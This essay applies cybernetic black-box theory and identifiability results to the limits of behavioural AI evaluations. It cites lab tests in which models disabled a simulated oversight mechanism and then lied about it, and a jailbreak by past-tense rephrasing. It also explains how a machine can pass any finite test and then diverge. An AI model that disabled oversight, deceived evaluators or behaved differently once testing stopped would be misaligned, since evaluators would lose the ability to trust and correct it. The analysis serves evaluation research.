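# Cybernetic black-box theory and the limits of behavioural testing of AI

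## What a black-box experiment is, and how AI evaluations resemble one

A black box is any system that an investigator studies only through its inputs and outputs. The term comes from electrical engineering, where an engineer studied a sealed case by feeding signals into some terminals and reading others. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) devoted a chapter to the problem. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. One of his examples was a secret, sealed bomb-sight that was defective. Someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

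Ashby asked which properties of a box's contents an experimenter can discover from outside, and which stay hidden however long the testing goes on. Edward F. Moore, an American mathematician, proved theorems about this question in the same year, and automata theorists and control engineers have added to them since. The question matters for AI because companies, governments and outside evaluators judge AI models largely by what the models write and do under test, and draw conclusions about safety from the results.

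The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "black box" in a looser sense, to mean that researchers often cannot trace how an AI model's input leads to its output, even when they can see its internals. In Ashby's sense, whether a system is a black box depends on how someone studies it. The same model is a black box to a customer who sends it prompts but not to an engineer who examines its internals, even if the engineer doesn't understand them.

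### Ashby's protocol

Before the first test, the experimenter has to decide what counts as an input or an output, since there are indefinitely many ways to act on and observe any real object. Ashby pictured the inputs as levers and the outputs as dials. The experimenter then records the lever positions and dial readings in order of time, producing what Ashby called a protocol. In his example, the box has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter leaves it alone, and it hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 the experimenter flips a switch marked K, and the hum rises to 480. At 11.20 the experimenter accidentally pushes a button marked "!", and the box gets 20°C hotter.

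A system's state is the internal condition that, together with the next input, determines what it does next. A finite-state machine has finitely many states, inputs and outputs, and its next state depends only on its present state and the input. Each input selects a rule for how the state changes, so a machine with a three-position lever has three ways of behaving.

Ashby's worked example has two possible inputs (α and β) and four possible outputs (f, g, h and j). The protocol runs for 17 steps.

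| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | α | α | α | α | α | β | β | β | α |
| Output | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h |

| Step | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | α | β | α | β | β | α | β | α |
| Output | j | f | h | j | f | h | j | f |

Seventeen entries give sixteen transitions. At step 1 the input was α and the output g, and at step 2 the output was j, so under α, g went to j. At step 6 the input was β and the output f, and h followed, so under β, f went to h. Only the movement of the output matters here, because the experimenter chose the inputs. Sorting all sixteen transitions by the input and output they started from gives this table:

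| Input | from f | from g | from h | from j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
| β | h, h, h | (none) | h, h | f, f |

The experimenter now checks whether each cell is single-valued, meaning that all the letters in it agree, and finds that every cell is. Six cells hold more than one transition, giving nine repeats that could have contradicted an earlier result, and none did. The cell for α and g holds only one transition, so it could not have failed. So far the box behaves like a determinate machine, and the experimenter can use the table to predict its behaviour. Starting from f, the inputs β, β, α, α should produce h, h, j, f.

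The cell for β and g is empty. The box showed g only once, at the start, when the input was α, and none of the recorded transitions leads back to g. The experimenter cannot infer the missing entry from the other seven cells, because they don't constrain it.

This example is easy because the dials show everything that matters about the box's condition, so the visible output can serve as the state. When part of the state is hidden, a system may appear determinate to one observer but not to another who sees less of it.

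### All that, and nothing more

The table reorders the protocol without adding any information. From this Ashby drew his main conclusion, that everything an experimenter can learn from a black box with given inputs and outputs comes from re-coding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". In keeping with this limit, he reported only that the box had followed a single-valued rule throughout the protocol's 17 steps, which does not establish whether it would do so on the eighteenth.

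*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) gives a formal argument that black-box testing alone cannot show that a system lacks some behaviour, or that the tester has seen everything it does. A hypothetical system capable of every behaviour could also do whatever the tester sees the real system do, so no observation can rule out that the real system is capable of every behaviour too.

In Ashby's box, three observations of h settle what happens to f under β only if we already assume that the box is determinate. On that assumption, even one observation would rule out every other result in the cell. But the assumption comes from outside the protocol, and nine agreeing repeats make it plausible without proving it. Much of black-box theory consists of working out which outside assumptions support which conclusions.

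Ashby held that an experimenter who knows nothing about a box needs no skill to choose its inputs. The experimenter has no fact to justify one sequence of lever positions over another, so throwing a die is as defensible as any other method. Ashby added that someone who has handled boxes of the same class may be able to use that experience to explore more efficiently.

### An AI model in the same terms

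A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A behavioural test, or behavioural evaluation, consists of giving a model inputs and judging only its outputs.

The prompt is the input, and the model's text is the output. When the model uses software tools, its actions are also outputs, and what the tools return is further input. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests of this kind in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. The researchers' evidence was a protocol, a chronological record of the instructions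 and questions the models received and the commands and answers they produced.

A language model's context, the full sequence of tokens it is processing at a given moment, serves as its state. With the weights fixed, the context determines the probabilities of the next token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) formalises this by treating a model as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are the token sequences that fit into the model's context window. There are finitely many of them, so an evaluator could in principle draw up Ashby's table for a language model.

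In practice there are too many rows to do this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different contexts of just ten tokens, and real prompts are far longer. Ashby's table had only eight cells, and his protocol still missed one. Evaluators therefore have to choose which inputs to test. They cannot sensibly follow his advice to choose by rolling a die, because nearly every random string of tokens is gibberish that no user would type. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) observes that the input space is so large that evaluators must rely on heuristics to find relevant inputs, and that the way they design those inputs biases the results. In Ashby's terms, they are drawing on experience with boxes of the same class. This is reasonable, but the findings then depend partly on whether the new model resembles the old ones.

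Language models also differ from the worked example because chance affects their answers. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a cell of the table can hold more than one value. Ashby offered two ways to handle this kind of variation. The experimenter can take more variables into account, like a chemist whose results become regular once he allows for traces of chloride. For a language model, the missing variable is the random number used in each draw, which an evaluator working through a public interface usually cannot control. Alternatively, the experimenter can predict probabilities instead of single outcomes. Ashby gave the example of a roulette wheel. Nobody can say whether the next throw will be red, but the probability of red is steady at about a half, so a scientist can study that probability.

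Evaluators of AI models mostly take this second course, running a prompt many times and reporting how often the model refuses, succeeds, or lies. Each cell then holds a probability distribution instead of a letter, and single-valuedness means that the distribution stays the same whenever the context recurs. Filling a cell therefore takes many visits, while one is enough for a determinate machine.

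### Levels of access

How much of this an evaluator can do depends on the access the developer allows. An evaluator who sees only outputs must estimate every probability by repeating prompts. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 2 per cent of the time. A hundred trials will produce about two such answers, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. An evaluator who can also see output probabilities gets the figure from one query. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main benefits of deeper access. The gain is smaller for long answers, because a harmful reply can be worded in many ways and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every version.

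Mechanistic access is the ability to read or alter a model's weights and activations. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and the activations are the numbers the model computes from them while it processes a particular input. An evaluator with this access is no longer running a black-box experiment, even if the readings turn out not to be useful. Training data is a different kind of evidence, because it records how the developer made the machine. Charnock and colleagues expect it to help evaluators infer which dangerous capabilities a model may have learned, and so which tests to design.

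Writers on AI evaluation label these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define them differently. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access can mean only that the evaluator receives an output's probability along with the output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses the term for the access of a company that runs someone else's model and has the logs and system prompts (the standing instructions placed ahead of a user's messages) but not the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide the levels in another way in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

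| What the evaluator receives | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and actions only | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| The model's written reasoning | black-box | grey-box | not placed |
| Unnormalised scores for the next token | grey-box | grey-box | not placed |
| System prompts | counted as information | counted as information | grey-box |
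| Weights and full activations | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| Training data | counted as information | white-box | white-box |

A claim that someone tested a model with "grey-box access" therefore means little until the evaluator lists what the developer handed over.

Time also limits the protocol. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model, had a week or less. They note that evaluators given three weeks or less can seldom design new tests or re-run failed ones.

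### How far evaluators rely on behaviour

*AI Evaluation* (2014) already described the black-box approach, which judges systems by their behaviour, as the usual one, because assessing AI systems from their design had become difficult or impossible as they grew more complex and their behaviour more random. Restricted access now adds to the difficulty for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only query a model through its interface. A few government institutes had tried out deeper access, such as to internal documents or a model's reasoning.

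Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on such evaluations. Their report also lists the capabilities that might let an AI system escape human control, including deception, and defines each one purely by observable outputs and their effects. Deception, for instance, is defined as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This definition requires no assumptions about inner experience, so an evaluator can apply it using only a protocol.

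The same report warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Two different problems contribute to this gap. One is that the evaluator may misinterpret an output even when the protocol is accurate. A model can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by using a shortcut, or because its training data contained the question, and developers often do not disclose enough about that data for outsiders to check whether it did.

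The other problem is Ashby's empty cell. Deployment supplies inputs that the tests left out, so the record doesn't show how the system responds to them. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. They also describe a study of language models further trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

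## Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour

An experimenter with unlimited time could fill every cell of Ashby's table and predict everything the box would do, but still not know how the box does it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* Ashby illustrated this with relays, which are electrically operated switches. His box has two relays, X and Y, and conducts between two terminals only when both are on. The simplest circuit puts two contacts in series, one that closes when X is on and one that closes when Y is on. A second circuit adds a third contact in parallel with the Y contact, wired to close only when X is off. It behaves the same way, because the X contact is open whenever the third contact is closed. The mathematician Claude Shannon had already shown that any given behaviour of this kind can be produced by indefinitely many circuits.

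Ashby also matched a mechanical system to an electrical one. In the mechanical system, the experimenter turns an axle, a spring passes the motion on to a heavy wheel, and a trough of liquid slows the wheel down. One dial shows the position of the axle and another the position of the wheel. In the electrical system, the experimenter sets a voltage across a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in series, and a meter shows how much charge has passed. Both systems obey an equation of the form

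a·z″ + b·z′ + c·z = w

where w is the input, z is the output, z′ is the rate at which z changes, and z″ is the rate at which z′ changes. If the engineer chooses matching components and starts both systems from rest, any sequence of inputs produces the same readings on both. With the middle of each apparatus covered, Ashby wrote, the two are "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests".

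A numerical example shows that the dial readings don't determine the mechanism. Suppose the wheel has inertia 2, the liquid friction 1 and the spring stiffness 4, in suitable units. The equation is 2v″ + v′ + 4v = 4u, where u is the axle's position and v is the wheel's. Dividing by 4 gives 0.5v″ + 0.25v′ + v = u, which is also the equation of a circuit with a coil of 0.5, a resistor of 0.25 and a capacitor of 1. A second wheel with inertia 4, friction 2 and stiffness 8 obeys the same equation. A quantity is identifiable if ideal input-output data would fix it uniquely, so the ratio of friction to stiffness is identifiable here, but the friction is not.

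### Equality up to an isomorphism

Ashby concluded that complete data specify a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism". Two machines are isomorphic if someone can turn the table of one into the table of the other by renaming, with each old name matched to exactly one new name. He gave these two machines as an example:

| Machine M | from a | from b | from c | from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input α | a | c | d | c |
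| Input β | b | a | d | c |

| Machine N | from g | from h | from j | from k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input δ | k | j | h | g |
| Input ε | k | h | g | g |

N's table matches M's in every entry if g, h, j and k are renamed c, a, b and d, and δ and ε are renamed β and α, although the two tables look unrelated before the renaming. For instance, N goes from j to g under ε, which becomes "from b to c under α", as in M's table. In a black-box experiment the experimenter has already settled the names of the inputs and outputs, so only the names of hidden states remain arbitrary.

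Renaming sounds harmless, but some equivalent descriptions also disagree about which parts of the machine interact. Ashby gave a system with two variables whose next values are

x′ = ½(x + y)² + y and y′ = ½(x + y)² + x

Suppose a system has two variables, x and y, that change in steps according to x′ = y + (x + y)²/2 and y′ = x + (x + y)²/2, where the dash marks the next value. Each variable affects the other. The same system can also be described by the difference u = x − y and the sum v = x + y. Subtracting and adding the two equations gives u′ = −u and v′ = v + v², so u and v never affect each other. If the variables are hidden and only their combined effects reach the dials, a tester cannot tell whether the box contains two parts that interact or two that don't.

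### Moore's smallest machine

Edward Moore's 1956 paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, stated the limit precisely for finite-state machines. Two machines are indistinguishable if no input-output experiment can tell them apart. A machine is strongly connected if, for any two of its states, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other. Moore proved in Theorem 4 that, among all the machines indistinguishable from a given strongly connected machine, the one with the fewest states is unique apart from the names of its states. He called it the reduced form.

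A box has a button and a lamp. Inside is a counter with states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each press moves it on by one, a press at 3 takes it back to 0, and the lamp is on at 1 and 3. To reduce this machine, we first group the states by output, which gives {0, 2} with the lamp off and {1, 3} with the lamp on. We then split any group whose members go to different groups on the same input. A press takes 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, which share a group, and takes 1 and 3 to 2 and 0, which also share a group. Neither group needs splitting, so the reduced form is a two-state toggle that switches the lamp at every press.

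The counter records the number of presses modulo four, but reducing it to the toggle keeps only whether that number is odd or even. A tester who inferred from the lamp that the counter had two internal states would be wrong, though right that any box with this behaviour needs at least two. Complete behavioural data therefore set a minimum on the number of internal states, but no maximum.

Moore's reduction merges two states only when no observer of the outputs could ever tell them apart. The simplification that Ashby called a homomorphism can merge states that a sharper observer could distinguish. Ashby described, for example, a five-state machine that looks like a two-state machine to an observer who cannot tell some of its states apart.

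Ashby's 17-step box, which left g after the first step and never returned, shows why strong connection matters. From step 2 onwards, a box with only the states f, h and j would have given the same record. An experimenter who received the box at step 2 could not find out whether g had ever been one of its states.

### The same result for linear systems

Control engineers often describe a system by a state-space model, in which the hidden state is a list of numbers x:

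x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), y(t) = C·x(t)

The matrix A determines how the state x carries over from one step to the next, B how the input u affects the state, and C how the state appears in the output y. Let T be any invertible matrix, and describe the state by z = T·x. Substituting gives a model with the matrices TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹. Its output k steps after a single pulse of input is CT⁻¹·(TAT⁻¹)ᵏ⁻¹·TB. Each T⁻¹ cancels the T beside it, leaving CAᵏ⁻¹B, which is the output of the original model. A linear system's response to any input is a sum of such pulse responses, so if both models start from rest, they produce the same output for every input.

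With one state, the matrices are ordinary numbers. Take a = 0.5, and compare a system with b = 2 and c = 3 with another that has b = 6 and c = 1. Here T is 3. A pulse of size 1 gives:

| Steps after the pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State when b = 2, c = 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| State when b = 6, c = 1 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Output of either system | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The data determine a and the product bc, but not b and c separately. If an engineer measured the input amplifier on its own and found b = 2, they could deduce that c = 3, but that measurement would involve opening the box.

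The engineer Rudolf Kalman proved the linear counterpart of Moore's theorem in the early 1960s. A realisation is a model that reproduces a given input-output behaviour, and it is minimal if no other such model has fewer state variables. A larger realisation adds modes that the inputs cannot reach or the outputs do not show. Any two minimal realisations of the same behaviour are related by an invertible matrix T, which converts the state variables of one into those of the other. Every invertible T gives a minimal realisation, so even the minimal description has infinitely many versions. They all share the eigenvalues of A, the matrix that describes how the state changes without input. These eigenvalues determine how quickly the system's responses grow, fade or oscillate.

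### Weights that compute the same function

In a neural network, each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A ReLU unit outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer multiplies each unit's output by that unit's outgoing weights and adds up the results across units.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two ways to change the weights of these networks without changing the function they compute. An engineer can reorder the units in a layer, moving each unit's weights with it, because the next layer only adds up their contributions. They can also multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, a unit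 with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3·max(0, 2x). With weights 6 and 1, it contributes max(0, 6x), which is the same for every x. At x = 5, both contribute 30, but the unit's activation is 10 in one network and 30 in the other.

Language models also use attention to combine information from different tokens, and here the freedom is closer to Kalman's matrix T. Attention compares tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so an engineer can apply an invertible change to one and cancel it in the other. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) derives the full set of such changes for grouped-query attention, in which several sets of queries share the same keys. For standard multi-head attention, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that the known changes account for every case of equivalence outside a negligible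 set of weights. Both results concern an attention layer by itself, not a whole language model.

Mathematicians have asked when such changes are the only ones that leave a network's function the same. Héctor Sussmann answered this in 1992 for networks with one output and one hidden layer of tanh units. The tanh function is a smooth S-shaped curve with tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so reversing the sign of all of a unit's weights, incoming and outgoing, has no effect on the function. If two such networks compute the same function and both are minimal, meaning that neither has more hidden units than it needs, they differ only in the order of their units and in these signs. For ten hidden units this allows 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, settings of the weights, but they are all the same network under different labels. Sussmann also tied minimality to a condition on the weights called irreducibility,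 as *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) explains. This condition rules out units that are plainly superfluous, such as one with an outgoing weight of zero or a duplicate of another unit.

In 1994, Charles Fefferman extended the result to tanh networks with many layers, showing that a network's function determines even the number of layers and their sizes. His proof excluded networks with exact coincidences, such as a weight of zero or two biases of equal size in the same layer. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) notes that Fefferman chose these conditions to make the proof work, and that they still allow "generic" networks. Vlačić and Bölcskei fully settled the tanh case in *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020).

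ReLU networks are less well behaved. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), Zhang and Bölcskei give a small example. Writing ρ for ReLU, they compare

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) and ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

The network for the left-hand formula has two hidden layers, and the network for the right-hand formula has one. Both return 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. So even knowing a ReLU network's output for every input may not be enough to determine how many layers it has.

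Zhang and Bölcskei also characterise this freedom completely for inputs between 0 and 1, if the networks meet a mild non-degeneracy condition. They translate each network into a formula of a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. Two networks compute the same function exactly when one formula can be turned into the other in a finite number of steps, each using an axiom of that logic. They took the idea from Shannon, who had treated switching circuits such as Ashby's relay networks as formulae of ordinary two-valued logic. Their result gives rules for moving between equivalent networks, but doesn't describe all the equivalent weights within one architecture. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), no general description of that kind is yet known for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

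Some ReLU networks are identifiable, meaning that the function determines their weights up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of identifiable weight settings. The theorem does not establish that most trained networks are identifiable, though the title could be read that way. It also implies that the number of independent ways the function can vary is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, since each hidden unit has one free scale. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, and its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

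Grillo and Montúfar found a second region where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though every unit is needed. In Moore's and Kalman's theorems, the smallest machine is unique apart from relabelling, but the smallest deep ReLU network need not be.

Behaviour constrains some of a network's internals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under standard non-degeneracy assumptions, models with the same behaviour have final-layer activations related by an invertible linear change plus a constant shift. The result resembles Kalman's but covers only the final layer.

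All these uniqueness theorems assume that we know the exact function and what kind of network computes it. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) reviews methods that use some of the theorems' ideas to recover a ReLU network's weights by querying it. Even when the weights are known, there may be several explanations of what they do.

### Block's lookup table

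A tester who does not know what kind of machine is in the box cannot assume it has weights. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used the example of a machine without weights to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. That view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

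Block limits the test to an hour, and only so much typing fits into that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. For every opening remark that a judge could type, a team of programmers stores one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour runs out. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the judge's remarks so far and prints the stored reply. It answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence it displays is that of the programmers.

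Nobody could build Block's table-lookup machine, because its table would be too large. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) allows the judge 500 characters a turn, which makes more than 10⁷¹⁵ opening remarks possible even with only lower-case letters and spaces. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle to show that the capacity to behave sensibly does not guarantee intelligence.

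Moore's theorem applies directly to a lookup table that stores its replies in a tree. Each position in the tree is a state, and the judge's remark is the input. An hour-long conversation never returns to its start, but adding a reset button that returns the machine there makes it strongly connected. If an ordinary program that works out its answers gives the same replies as the table for an hour and has the same reset, the two machines have the same reduced form, which doesn't show whether the replies were stored or calculated.

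This equivalence depends on what the judge can observe. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer over a hard division than over an easy sum, so a judge with a stopwatch could expose the table unless the programmers had stored the timing of each reply as well as its words. The equivalence also depends on the length of the test. Block's programmers could in principle make a table that passes a test of any fixed length, but every such table eventually runs out, so a longer test would distinguish it from a program that can keep talking.

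McDermott disagrees with Block about what the table shows. If researchers had a computational model of a human mind, they could turn it into a table automatically, without a team of writers inventing the replies. They would apply rules that rewrite a program into an equivalent one that does its work in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who would attribute mental states to the original program should also attribute them to its optimised version, and that nobody can simply assume the table is unintelligent.

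This is a serious objection to Block's verdict on the table, because his "toaster" remark depends on the idea that programmers think up every reply. It does not affect the underdetermination, since McDermott's table and the program it came from are still different mechanisms with the same behaviour. Block claimed only that some ways of producing behaviour rule intelligence out, not that every difference of mechanism matters. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information differently.

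### Whether a hidden difference can matter for safety

A difference between two AI models that no input can reveal arguably doesn't matter for safety. A deployed model affects the world through its outputs, so two models that give the same outputs, with the same probabilities, for every possible input will do the same good and the same harm. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, similarly concludes from Ashby's matched machines that mechanisms "become irrelevant" if observers cannot tell them apart through input and output. Block quotes a similar view from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language would have as much right as a human speaker to be credited with knowledge of it, whatever its internal mechanism.

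The argument is sound if nobody changes the model and the harms depend only on its outputs. But developers do change models. Suppose a technician rewires the box with the lamp so that the lamp lights only in the highest-numbered state. If the box holds a toggle, the lamp still switches at every press, but if it holds the four-state counter, the lamp now lights once in every four presses. The same change makes the two machines behave differently, although no earlier test could have told them apart.

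Fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a finished model on new examples, can make equivalent neural networks behave differently. The ReLU unit with weights 2 and 3 is equivalent to the one with weights 6 and 1, and both output 6 when x is 1. Suppose a developer trains both to output 7 instead, using gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. If the error is half the squared difference from 7 and the step size is 0.01, one step changes 2 and 3 to 2.03 and 3.02, and changes 6 and 1 to 6.01 and 1.06. The units then output about 6.13 and 6.37.

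An inactive unit can hide a larger difference between networks. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that if a ReLU unit is inactive for every input in the domain, its outgoing weights can change without affecting the function. Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1 and a unit computes max(0, x − 10). Two otherwise identical networks could give this unit outgoing weights of 0 and 1,000, and their outputs would match on every permitted input. If someone later changed the bias from −10 to 0 in both, the unit would contribute nothing in the first network and 1,000x in the second. Gradient descent would not change this bias, because an inactive unit receives no gradient, but someone could edit it directly. In a deeper network, training might also activate such a unit by changing the layers before it. These toy examples show that equivalent models can diverge after a change, but they don't show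 how often trained models do so.

A defender of the objection can reply that the altered model is a new box, and that the developer should test it again. This works as long as the developer controls every alteration. It doesn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, because the people who modify it may not test it. We could also count the fine-tuning data as an input. On that view the two models were never equivalent, and the experimenter missed the difference by not varying that input.

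Claims about motives raise a different difficulty, because behaviour depends on several mental states at once. Block reviews this argument, which comes from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone only if he knows that it is ice cream and has no stronger reason to refuse. Different combinations of states can therefore produce the same behaviour. A person may groan because he is in pain and has ordinary preferences, or because he feels no pain but badly wants to appear to be in pain. Similarly, in the linear example, the data determine the product bc but not b or c individually.

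In the same way, a model might refuse to help with a weapon because its training gave it an aversion to harm, or because it pursues approval and predicts that refusing will earn it. If both motives would produce refusals in exactly the same cases, no behavioural test can favour one explanation over the other. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception in terms of outputs, so a finding of deception in their sense does not establish a motive. People usually ask about a model's motives to predict what it will do after more training or in situations that nobody has tried, where an aversion to harm and a pursuit of approval could lead to different actions. For a frozen model, a sceptic may be right that a motive which changes no output is an idle hypothesis.

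Nobody ever establishes by testing that two models agree on every input. An evaluator who tried Zhang and Bölcskei's two networks at a million points between 0 and 1 would find that both always return x. The plain network ρ(x) also returns x at those points, but at x = 2 it returns 2 while the other two return 1. Likewise, a table of a thousand stored sums gives the same answers as a working adder if the evaluator asks only for those sums. An evaluator who knew which mechanism was inside would know what to expect from a sum outside that thousand.

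The past-tense rephrasings that got around a model's safety training raise the same issue. Suppose one model refuses harmful requests because of what they ask for, and another because of how people usually word them. Both would have a perfect record in a test that used only the usual wording.

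## How long an experiment must be to identify a machine

Ashby's spring and circuit would give the same readings however long the test went on. A test that stops also leaves open machines that a longer test would have ruled out. Theorem 2 of Moore's 1956 paper proves that for any machine and any experiment on it, there is another machine that would have produced the same record, although some further experiment would tell the two apart.

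### A machine that passes any given test

Suppose a machine S has n states and the experiment lasts k steps, so the experimenter records k outputs. The proof consists of building a second machine, T:

1. Make k + 1 copies of S's states and number the copies from 0 to k. T then has n(k + 1) states.
2. Wherever S moves from one state to another on some input, let T move to the corresponding state in the next copy. The last copy has no next one, so there T moves to the corresponding state in the same copy.
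3. In copies 0 to k − 1, give every state the output it has in S. In the last copy, give every state a different output.

T starts in copy 0 and moves up one copy at each step, so its first k outputs match S's and every later output differs. If the experimenter has several specimens of the machine, or can reset it, k is the length of the longest run.

Take the box whose lamp switches at every press of a button. It has two states, so for a three-step experiment T has eight.

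| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on S | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Copy that T is in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lamp on T | off | on | off | off | on | off |

For an experiment of 1,000 steps, T needs 2,002 states. Eleven two-way switches are enough, since they have 2,048 settings. For an experiment a million times longer, 31 switches are enough. The tester's work grows in proportion to k, while the memory needed to defeat the test grows only with the logarithm of k.

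Unlike the extra states of the four-state counter in the previous section, T's extra states affect the lamp. An experimenter misses this effect only if they stop too soon.

In *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, Chris Fields (2018) argues from Moore's theorem that observations can show that a system varies in certain ways, which sets a lower bound on the number of its states. They never set an upper bound, because they cannot show that the system varies only in those ways. Researchers can still build a model from the data and test it further, but they cannot establish from observations that the model is complete. Fields also uses the theorem to derive analogues of several limits in quantum physics, a much more ambitious argument that the result about machines does not depend on.

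### Assuming a maximum size

T always has more states than S, so an experimenter who knows the maximum number of states the box can have may be able to rule out T. This knowledge restricts the model class, which is the set of machines the experimenter considers possible before testing starts.

Moore's Theorem 9 gives a length that is then sufficient. Suppose the box has n states, m possible inputs and p possible outputs, that it is strongly connected, and that no two of its states are indistinguishable. Some experiment of at most

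n^(nm+2) · pⁿ / n!

steps will identify it. Most of this formula counts candidates. For each of the n states and m inputs there are n possible next states, which gives n^(nm) transition tables, and there are pⁿ ways to assign outputs to the states. Dividing by n! removes the machines that differ only in the names of their states. The remaining factor allows n² steps for each candidate.

With four states, two inputs and two outputs, there are at most about 43,700 candidate machines, and the bound on the experiment's length is about 699,000 steps. A fifth state raises the bound to 65 million steps. With ten states it is about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ steps, which would take 89 years at a billion steps a second. Even after identifying the machine, the experimenter may not know which state it started in, as Moore's Theorem 1 shows.

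Moore's figure is for an experimenter with a single machine and no way to restart it. A reset button makes the task much easier. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, use the fact that any two machines with n states each that behave differently can be told apart by some input sequence of at most 2n − 1 symbols. The experimenter can identify the machine by trying every sequence of that length, resetting the box each time. For four states and two inputs there are 128 sequences of seven symbols, or 1,024 steps including the resets. This is far fewer than 699,000, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with n.

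### The combination lock

No method can avoid this growth entirely, because some machines work like combination locks. Moore's example has n states in a row. In each state, one input moves the machine forward and every other input sends it back to the start. Only the last state produces an unusual output, so the tester sees nothing unusual until the machine has received the right n − 1 inputs in succession.

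Suppose a lock has four states and two buttons, 0 and 1, and its lamp lights only after the correct code of three presses. There are eight possible codes. If the tester stops before trying 0-1-1, the record is the same whether the box is a lock with that code or a box whose lamp never lights. To rule out every possible lock, the tester must try all eight codes. The codes can overlap, and the shortest sequences that contain all eight, such as 0001011100, take ten presses. In general, a lock with n states and m buttons has m^(n−1) possible codes, and testing them all takes more than m^(n−1) steps if the lock has more than two states. Overlapping the codes doesn't always work, because a lock may miss a code that begins in the middle of a failed attempt.

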